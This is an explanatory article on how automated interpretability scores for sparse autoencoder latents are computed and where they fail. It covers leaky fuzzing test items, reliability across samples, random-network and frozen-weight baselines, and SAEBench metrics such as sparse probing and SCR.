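Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, proposed two yes-or-no tests that take less. In detection, the scorer reads an excerpt and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

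Suppose a latent described as "baseball positions" fires on "shortstop" in "the shortstop dropped the ball". In detection, the correct answer for this excerpt is yes. In fuzzing, the correct answer is yes if "shortstop" is marked and no if "dropped" is marked.

Both tests use positives, where the correct answer is yes, and negatives, where it is no. A common score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

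With 20 positive and 5 negative examples, a scorer that always answered yes would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost about $600 to $700 by detection or fuzzing, and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation. The three methods don't measure quite the same thing. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing scores and 0.44 for detection scores.

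One latent fires on parts of web addresses. Its description scored 0.97 by fuzzing but 0.19 by simulation, because the grading model could use it to recognise that marks on a web address were probably right, but not to predict which parts would activate the latent. Another latent was described as firing on verbs that link a subject to more information. That description scored 0.90 by fuzzing but 0.43 by detection, because it gave the right kind of word, but such verbs also appear in many texts where the latent does not fire.

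### What is independent of the models

The activations on the test excerpts are real data that neither the explainer nor the scorer can change. If both models share a mistaken idea of what the latent responds to, their predictions will usually be wrong and the score will be low. This makes the procedure less circular than asking a language model whether a description seems to fit.

The score still depends on the explainer and the scorer as well as the latent. A low score may mean that the latent follows no clear pattern, that the explainer missed the pattern, or that the scorer misapplied a good description. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores. Combining several explainers could correct some mistakes, though not those that all of them make.

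The score depends on which test items a program selects. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its description is just "the word 'stop'". If the negatives are random excerpts, hardly any will contain "stop", so a good scorer will have a balanced accuracy close to 1. If every negative contains "stop" in some other phrase, the same scorer will mark them all as matches, and its balanced accuracy will be 0.5.

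Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem with random negatives. They suggest taking negatives from texts that activate latents with similar directions, and cite earlier work in which many descriptions did not distinguish between such latents. A good score against random negatives therefore shows that a description is roughly right, but not whether a narrower one would be better.

### Sorting the items without reading them

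The way a program builds the test items can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests whose results Neuronpedia stores. A typical test of one latent has 20 excerpts that activate the latent (positives) and 5 that do not activate it at all (negatives).

In a positive, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that excerpt. In a negative, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of tokens per positive on which the latent fires at all, rounded up.

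Suppose the latent fires on four tokens in every positive, with strengths of 10, 6, 2 and 1. Only the first two reach the cut-off of 3, so each positive has two marks, while each negative has four. A grader could sort all 25 items correctly by rejecting those with four marks and accepting the rest, without reading the description or the excerpts.

Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored tests covering 500 latents of an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. Negatives averaged 3.6 marks and positives 1.9. Rejecting every item that had the same number of marks as the negatives gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

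The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks on the negatives. A version without that information, which rejects the items with the most marks in the test, scored 0.905. Chen devised this version after seeing the first results, then tested it unchanged on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844.

This weaker rule fails when a positive has more marks than the negatives. If one of the 20 positives in the example had five marks, the rule would reject only that one and accept all five negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.475. The negatives had the most marks in 875 of 1,001 cases in the first set of GPT-2 tests, but in only 19 of 27 tests on Gemma-2-2B. On those 27 tests, the rule scored 0.837 and the language models 0.794, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few tests.

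Other test sets have similar flaws. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is on the ninth token in 91% of the activating ones. Predicting activity only on that token gives an average simulation score of 0.73. In the current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, every fuzzing negative has a mark at the same position. A rule that rejects items with a mark there scored 0.978.

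Simulation can also give credit to a description that identifies which texts activate a neuron but not which words do. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 0, 4 on one four-token text and 0, 0, 0, 0 on another. Predicting 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.38. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from Bills and colleagues, Chen found that predicting each text's true average activation for all its tokens scored 0.288, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. The averages come from the real activations, so 0.288 is an upper limit for such predictions, and GPT-4 could not have used this method. A description that identifies the right kind of text deserves some credit, but a single correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from identifying the right words. Chen recommends reporting that part separately.

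### Whether the scorers used the shortcuts

To test whether the language models had used this shortcut, Chen gave the negatives the same pattern of marks as the positives, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models that produced the stored results, changed by only 0.001, so Llama had apparently been judging the words and not the marks. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, so it may have relied partly on position. Chen could not test Gemini again because its provider had shut it down.

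Paulo and colleagues had already checked their own tests by giving the scorer random descriptions. The median score was 0.51 by both fuzzing and detection, compared with about 0.75 for real descriptions. A scorer that ignored the descriptions and counted marks would have done equally well with random and real ones.

Chen proposes two requirements that a score should meet before it counts as evidence about a description. The score must beat every rule that ignores the description, and a description taken from another latent must do no better than those rules. The first requirement seems too strict, because Llama fails it on Neuronpedia's original items even though removing the difference in marks hardly affected its score. Swapping the descriptions tests more directly whether the scorer is using them.

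Shuffling the descriptions works as a control when the items are less predictable. Chen cut 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text, so the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Across 49 latents, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A small Llama model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Simulation scores can therefore reflect how well a description fits its latent, though no score in this experiment was high.

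Chen did not find that published rankings of latents or autoencoders are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 latents similarly on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on the ordinary web text, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen also rescored two Gemma-2-9B autoencoders, for which Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73. Removing the difference in marks changed the gap between their scores by only 0.004.

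These results don't confirm the rankings either. Llama's scores slightly favoured the autoencoder with the lower published score, whichever marks Chen used, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The test for harm to rankings used one scorer and 49 latents. When Chen added a position cue to real excerpts, scores rose but the order of the latents barely changed, so it is unclear whether the test would detect a serious reordering.

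### Scoring the same latents again

If a score describes a latent, it should stay about the same when a researcher repeats the test with a different sample of texts. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random sample of activating texts, the explainer and the wording of the description, one at a time, and kept the same scorer. Besides the three usual scores, they tested purity, which measures whether a latent's strongest activations all fall on texts about the described concept.

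They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

Suppose the latents' average scores have a variance of 0.01, while repeated scores for the same latent have a variance of 0.03. The reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25. Values above 0.75 usually count as good and values below 0.5 as poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for one latent vary at least as much as scores for different latents.

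The first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of activating texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

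Rewording a description barely changed its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the scorer responded to the description's meaning. Drawing a new sample of texts from the same corpus changed every score substantially. When latents were ranked by simulation, detection or purity, the top ten in one sample were about as likely to be in the top ten in another as latents picked at random.

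Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, because a latent that responds to computer code may really be easier to describe using text from GitHub than from Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, two general text collections, and van der Ben and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise.

For every score and both models, these four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the autoencoder's architecture did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample of texts alone accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

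Architecture may have a small share because the designs produce latents that are about equally easy to describe. Averages over many latents are also steadier than individual scores. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score varied only between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, though the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. An average can therefore reveal a large difference between autoencoders, but a gap of 0.03 between results from different papers may be due only to the choice of texts. The case for choosing individual latents by their scores is much weaker.

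Reliability is different from validity, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Counting marks in Neuronpedia's tests would give nearly the same high score every time, but that score would not measure how good the descriptions are. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only reliability. Poor reliability still limits validity, because noise weakens a score's correlation with everything else. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with any stable property cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A detection score with a reliability of 0.18 could therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.42 with a latent's true interpretability.

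One remedy is to average the scores over several samples. By the usual formula for repeated measurements, raising a reliability of 0.18 to 0.75 would take about 14 samples. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend at least repeating the test on several samples and reporting how much the scores change.

### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 4 how well 81 descriptions fitted particular excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The fuzzing correlation looks inconsistent with the reliability of 0.35 in the table, since a score with that reliability should not correlate above 0.59 with anything stable. Fuzzing was probably more reliable in their tests, which generally used 200 excerpts per latent, or their latents may have differed more in quality.

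More recent scorers also agree with people fairly well. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *C2R* that GPT-5-mini matched human answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The match rate may overstate the agreement, because two judges will often agree by chance if one answer is much more common than the other. When GPT-5 repeated the scoring, its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the autoencoder design. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the two models come from the same company and may share some errors.

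For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a user study in which an automated score based on captions reflected people's judgments of description quality. People can also do the scoring themselves. In an experiment in *SAEExplainer* (2026), they read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the latent. This is harder than rejecting a random text, and it tests whether the description is specific enough to distinguish similar texts.

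Another approach does without descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a judge five excerpts, four of which activated the same latent, and asked for the odd one out. They also did the task themselves for 56 latents of a small language model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

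Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and of 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. The people usually did better than Claude, so it was probably not relying on patterns too subtle for a person to notice. However, both people had designed the test, so others might find it harder.

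Leaving out the description removes the explainer's mistakes from the score. A high score then shows that the texts activating a latent have something recognisable in common, but it doesn't support any particular description of it. The marks on the excerpts could still give away some answers. Paulo and Belrose gave the odd-one-out excerpt about as many marks as the others, so a grader can't find it simply by counting, but they placed its marks at random. Marks scattered over unrelated words might stand out. They did in Neuronpedia's tests, where a rule that accepted only items whose marks formed one unbroken run scored 0.924 on GPT-2 Small.

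### New texts that should activate the latent

Detection and fuzzing take their positives from texts on which the latent fired, so they provide little information about texts on which it should have fired but did not. The baseball latent from the worked example fires on 40 of 1,000 texts, 30 of them about baseball, and misses 20 other baseball texts. A scorer that applies the description "baseball" perfectly accepts 30 of the 40 positives and rejects 940 of the 960 possible negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.86. If the latent had also fired on the 20 baseball texts it missed, the score would be 0.92. Missing 40% of the baseball texts therefore lowers the score by only about 0.05.

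Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for these misses directly. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a latent and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They leave the latent's written description out of the prompt because, if it were included, a failure could come from either the description or the latent. In early trials, adding a description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

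They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Most latents scored well, but of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Chance may explain some of the 82, since a latent that fires on 70% of such texts has about a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, but it is a poor explanation for the 23.

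People checked whether GPT-4.1-mini's new texts resembled the originals. Without knowing which were which, they compared new texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the latent's other activating texts, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. Only 1 of the 62 failures seemed unrelated. Most of the failures were therefore texts that a person would expect the latent to detect.

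Absorption, where a more specific latent fires instead, is one known cause of low sensitivity. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew wider. These results cover only some of each autoencoder's latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. At the largest size, this removed 79% of the latents, and the rest may be simpler than average.

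*From Input to Output* tests written descriptions in a similar way. A language model reads a description and writes some texts that should activate the latent and others that are close in meaning but should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the first group that activates the latent and the share of the second group that doesn't. It therefore penalises descriptions that are too broad as well as those that name the wrong thing. On 100 latents from Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on Neuronpedia's activating texts scored 82%, and 91% after an AI agent revised them.

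The agent used results from the same kind of test to decide what to change, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the descriptions to the test. A language model also chose which texts counted as close in meaning, and it may have overlooked the alternatives that mattered. But the latent's own activity determined whether each prediction was right. Because the texts were new, the test could also include cases that a random corpus sample would almost never contain.

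## Do the scores fall when nothing has been learned?

Suppose an autoencoder explains 85% of the variance in a network's activations, and a language model can usually predict where the autoencoder's latents fire. These results are evidence that the autoencoder found something the network learned only if the same procedure scores worse when nothing has been learned. Researchers test this with a random baseline, in which they replace some or all of the learned weights with random numbers, repeat the procedure and compare the scores.

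How large a drop is depends on what guessing would score. If a trained network scores 0.9 on a yes-or-no test and a random one scores 0.8, the random network gets 89% of the trained network's score. But guessing would give 0.5, so the share of the improvement over guessing that survives is

(random − guessing) / (trained − guessing) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75

A high surviving share means that the score would have been nearly as high if the network had learned nothing. The score alone therefore can't show that the trained network's latents reflect anything learned, though they may still be meaningful.

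### Saliency maps and probes

This test predates sparse autoencoders. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputed the maps. Simple gradient maps changed a lot, but maps from the popular method guided backpropagation still outlined the object. The outlines had looked convincing because the method tends to pick out edges in the image, whatever the network has learned.

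In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict random labels. Each word in the vocabulary had one label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words. Some flexible probes did well, so their high accuracy at predicting parts of speech was weaker evidence that the network represented grammar. Hewitt and Liang proposed reporting a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

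### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of the network at each size. The versions differ in their embeddings (the vectors the network looks up for each token before the first layer) and in their other weights.

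| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

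The noise control keeps the trained weights but replaces the input with noise. A word such as "baseball" gets a different vector each time it appears, so nothing in the activations can identify it. Automated interpretability should fail on this version, which makes it a baseline for the others.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at once. They sampled 100 latents from each, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, where the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the description. On the largest model, scores for the trained network and the three random networks largely overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The random networks were also generally closer than the control to the trained network in explained variance.

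The results do not seem to come from one poor choice of settings. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained autoencoders for two of the models on ten times as much text, and when they varied the number of latents on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-1B, they also tried a very small autoencoder with two latents per dimension and four active at once. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the full-sized autoencoders did, but its interpretability scores were similar to theirs.

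Researchers commonly replace a network's activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the network becomes at predicting text. This check is meaningless on a random network, which predicts text very badly with or without the replacement. The same is true of most tests of whether a network uses a feature, because a random network has no useful behaviour to disrupt.

### A contrary result on a smaller model

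On the small Pythia-70M model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues relate this to a 2023 experiment by Bricken and colleagues. They report that automated scores in that experiment effectively distinguished a trained one-layer language model from a random one.

The 2023 results were more mixed. Bricken and colleagues made the random network by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. A person rating latents without knowing their source found the trained network's latents more interpretable. A language model also used the descriptions to predict which words a latent would make more likely. It was typically right 74% of the time for the trained network and 50%, the level of guessing, for the shuffled one. The second result is unsurprising, because shuffling the output weights makes a latent's effect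 on the next word arbitrary.

The shuffled network had a higher median score on the usual test, which is predicting where a latent fires. More of its latents fired on just one token, which is easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher. The experiment contradicts the Pythia results on human ratings and effects on the output, but both show that the average score for predicting firing can be high without any learning.

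### How many different tokens activate a latent

To measure how far latents depend on single tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy. For each latent, they took the excerpts that activated it most strongly and worked out the share p_t of its total activity that fell on each token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

If all the activity falls on one token, H is 0. If it is spread equally over four tokens, H is 2.

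This measure did separate the networks. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more general properties of the text. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. One latent from a random version of Pythia-6.9B fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark", while a latent from the trained version fired on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

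The noise control also had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. Its latents fired on many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions predicted almost nothing. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have lower-scoring descriptions. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Comparing scores among latents with similar entropy would therefore be more informative than comparing averages.

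Entropy is still a crude measure of how abstract a latent is. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical writing has zero entropy, although the network has to use context to detect it. A latent that fires on several spellings of one word has higher entropy but may need no context.

The dependence on single tokens may partly explain why the gap narrows as models grow. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. With 64 latents per dimension, the autoencoder for the 70M model has about 33,000 latents, too few to give each token its own. The autoencoder for the 6.9B model has about 262,000. But on Pythia-160M the scores stayed fairly stable as the autoencoder grew from about 12,000 latents to 98,000, so the number of latents is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

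### Why a random network contains sparse features

It may seem odd that an autoencoder finds anything interpretable in a random network. The embeddings help to explain it. Let z be a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. Looking up the token's embedding is the same as computing

x = Ez

where the columns of E are the embeddings. This is a sum of very few directions, chosen from a set much larger than the number of dimensions. It has the structure that the superposition hypothesis attributes to trained networks, and it has it even when every embedding is random.

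The later layers need not destroy this structure. Heap and colleagues consider activations of the form x = Dz + noise, where z is sparse and the columns of D are feature directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The same features are active with the same strengths, but their directions are now the columns of WD. In the earlier example, the planted features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) fired with strengths 2 and 1 to give (2.6, 0.8). If W adds each vector's second number to its first, the directions become (1, 0) and (1.4, 0.8), and the activation becomes (3.4, 0.8), which is still twice the first direction plus the second.

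Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the algebra doesn't show what happens in a whole network. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU. They planted features in one dataset using the method of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, and made a comparison dataset of Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. They measured how much latent activity an autoencoder needed to reach a given explained variance.

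Before passing through the random network, the data with planted features had a much sparser reconstruction than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, because the noise had become almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely. The result was similar for GloVe, a set of trained word vectors. Both the vectors and the matching noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

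Random layers may therefore create sparse-looking activations as well as preserve sparse features from the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random language models. For the interpretability scores, the noise control suggests that preservation matters more. Its many layers of weights could have created sparse structure, but its scores stayed near chance when tokens no longer had consistent embeddings.

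### Random weights inside the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the autoencoder normally. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained network and restricting what the autoencoder could learn. They tried three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder's directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder trains normally, so the autoencoder can still learn when each latent should fire.
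- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. Only the firing threshold and the decoder can learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 latents active. For sparse probing, the researchers train a classifier on a single latent, the one whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a news topic. Causal editing is the RAVEL score, which measures how well one fact about an entity can be changed without changing others.

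| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match full training. They cite baseline scores of 0.69 for probing, 0.73 for editing and 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.72, 0.72 and 0.90 for full training. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. They don't say which baseline scored 0.87, but they separately report 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

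No single baseline in the table matches the fully trained autoencoder on every measure. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, the editing test. The frozen decoder achieves 87% of the fully trained autoencoder's gain over these scores on probing, but only 25% on editing. The soft-frozen decoder achieves 72% of the gain on probing and all of it on editing, and the frozen encoder achieves a little over 60% on both.

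### Which learning each baseline removes

The frozen decoder's success at probing is not very surprising, because probing uses only a latent's activity. The encoder computes that activity, and this baseline leaves the encoder free to learn. Automated interpretability scores depend on activity in the same way. For both measures, the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline, and it did worse than the frozen decoder. It had the lowest probing score in the table, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

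The frozen encoder still did better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Gemma's training also raises the score. If Gemma's activations differ between sports news and business news, many random projections of them will also differ a little, and the probing test picks the best of 73,728 latents. A good score therefore shows that a concept is present in Gemma's activations, but doesn't show that the autoencoder isolated it.

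The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. If d₀ is a latent's starting direction, the latent can move to

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where u is any direction perpendicular to d₀. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a given starting direction. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. That is higher than the average of 0.465 between the fully trained autoencoder's directions and the known units of the Sparse Transformer.

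Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any latent's starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen decoder must succeed without finding features. The calculation rules out a close match with an arbitrary feature but not a partial match, which may be enough for editing.

Their results with tighter limits support this objection. When they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681, which they describe as largely stable. With a frozen decoder, whose directions started in the same way but could not move, the score was 0.562. So the editing score does fall when the directions learn nothing, but letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) produced most of the gain over a frozen decoder.

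Probing with a single latent showed no such trend, as one would expect of a test that depends on the encoder. The score was 0.669 with fixed directions and between 0.637 and 0.659 with the three limits.

Explained variance also depends only partly on how much the directions have learned. In one ordinary training run, it reached 0.80 after 5% of the training, when most directions were still close to where they started, and ended at 0.86. The encoder and small adjustments to the directions seem to account for much of the reconstruction. But explained variance was at most 0.58 when the directions couldn't move at all, so it does respond to some learning.

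### How close the baselines came elsewhere

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B. The editing scores were again close, at 0.51 to 0.53 for the fully trained autoencoders and 0.48 to 0.52 for the baselines. But an edit with no effect scores about 0.5, so even the fully trained autoencoders barely succeeded, and these editing scores can't show whether learning matters.

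Full training had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probing in 21 and better editing in 20. The comparisons covered both models, two autoencoder designs and five frozen variants (some with different random starting values). Each used only three training runs per variant, so the cases without a significant difference are weak evidence that the scores were equal.

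The gap in probing scores also grew when the classifier could use five latents instead of one. On layer 12 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.849 and the best baseline 0.797 with five latents, compared with 0.721 and 0.692 with one. Korznikov and colleagues regard the gaps as too small to support even the weaker claim that groups of latents represent concepts. Whether they are too small is partly a matter of judgement, and the paper's advice to report the gap on each measure separately is more useful than a single pass or fail.

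The interpretability comparison comes from one training run and 200 latents per autoencoder. The texts that didn't activate a latent were chosen at random, so a difference of 0.02 doesn't show that the two sets of latents would score equally well if those texts were more similar to the ones that did.

### Uninformative scores or structure in the text?

The scores on random networks could be uninformative, because they would be high whatever the latents did. Or they could be accurate, because random networks preserve real patterns in the text and the autoencoder finds them.

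Most of the evidence suggests that automated interpretability scores reflect patterns in the text. The scores fell to about chance on the noise control, where tokens had no consistent embeddings. Paulo and colleagues also found that real latents with random descriptions scored at chance. A score above chance therefore requires both a pattern in the latent's firing and a description that fits it.

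Labels that go beyond single tokens also distinguish trained networks from random ones. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiment, coverage of the board properties was much higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. In the protein model that Simon and Zou shuffled, latents still matched types of amino acid, which are the model's input tokens, but not complex biological concepts. Heap and colleagues caution that board games differ from language, since a useful chess concept need not be rare as most words are. A single chess move also rarely reveals the whole position, so a network that only passed on its input tokens would score badly.

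If the scores were uninformative, the tracking and description claims would lose the most support, because automated scores are the main evidence for them in large autoencoders. If random networks preserve patterns in the text, both claims can still be true. The "Stark" latent does track the token "Stark", but Llama, the explainer, wrongly described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. That description would be an error in a trained network too.

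Either explanation weakens support for the unit claim. A direction that carries a token through a random network may be a real part of its activations, but it exists because the input contained that token, not because the network learned to represent anything. The frozen decoder's directions are random, so they are very unlikely to be Gemma's own units, yet one of its latents can classify texts almost as well as a latent from a fully trained autoencoder. A good probing score is therefore poor evidence that a latent's direction is one of the network's own units, even when that network is trained.

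Showing that a network uses a feature requires interventions. A high interpretability score isn't direct evidence of use, because a latent can track a word perfectly even in a random network that does nothing useful with it. The editing test is better evidence because, on the one layer where fully trained autoencoders clearly succeeded, fixing the directions at random removed most of that success. But directions that were only partly free to learn did as well as fully trained ones, so a good editing score doesn't show that a latent's direction is exactly the one the network uses.

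## Do the standard benchmarks rank better features higher?

A score that random weights can nearly match may still be useful for comparing trained autoencoders if better ones score higher. Researchers make many of these comparisons with SAEBench, a suite of eight metrics. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used the suite to score more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs.

Earlier sections covered three of the eight metrics: the automated interpretability score, RAVEL, and how well the network predicts text from reconstructed activations. A fourth measures absorption, and a fifth, "unlearning", measures whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology while leaving other knowledge intact. The last three are sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which test whether latents separate labelled concepts. In the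 usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka autoencoders with about 65,000 latents did best on five of the eight metrics, including the last three, although some other designs reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations better.

### From labels to a score

Sparse probing tests how well a few latents can answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a product review is positive. The researcher takes 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cuts each to 128 tokens, runs them through the network and the autoencoder, and averages each latent's activity over each text. The researcher then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" training texts and uses them to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum. Karvonen and colleagues used k = 1, 2 and 5. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the test texts, averaged over 35 questions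 about professions, products, sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics.

SCR measures whether removing a few latents can remove a bias from a probe. One version uses short biographies labelled by profession and gender:

1. Train a linear probe on the network's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The probe can succeed by detecting profession, gender or both.
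2. Train another probe to predict gender, and use it to score each latent j:

   attribution(j) = (dⱼ · p)(āⱼ⁺ − āⱼ⁻)

Here dⱼ is the latent's decoder direction, p is the gender probe's list of weights, and āⱼ⁺ and āⱼ⁻ are the latent's average activity on texts about each gender.
3. Set the N latents with the largest absolute scores to zero. Rebuild the activations, adding back what the autoencoder's original reconstruction missed.
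4. Test the profession probe, without retraining it, on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses.

The score compares the improvement with the largest one possible:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_fair − A_biased)

A_biased and A_ablated are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the ablation, and A_fair is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. Suppose the biased probe is right 70% of the time, the ablation raises this to 80%, and the fair probe reaches 95%. SCR is (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.4.

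TPP needs no biased data. The researcher trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. For each class i, they ablate the N latents with the highest attribution and measure how far the accuracy of every probe j falls:

TPP = mean over i = j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) − mean over i ≠ j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)

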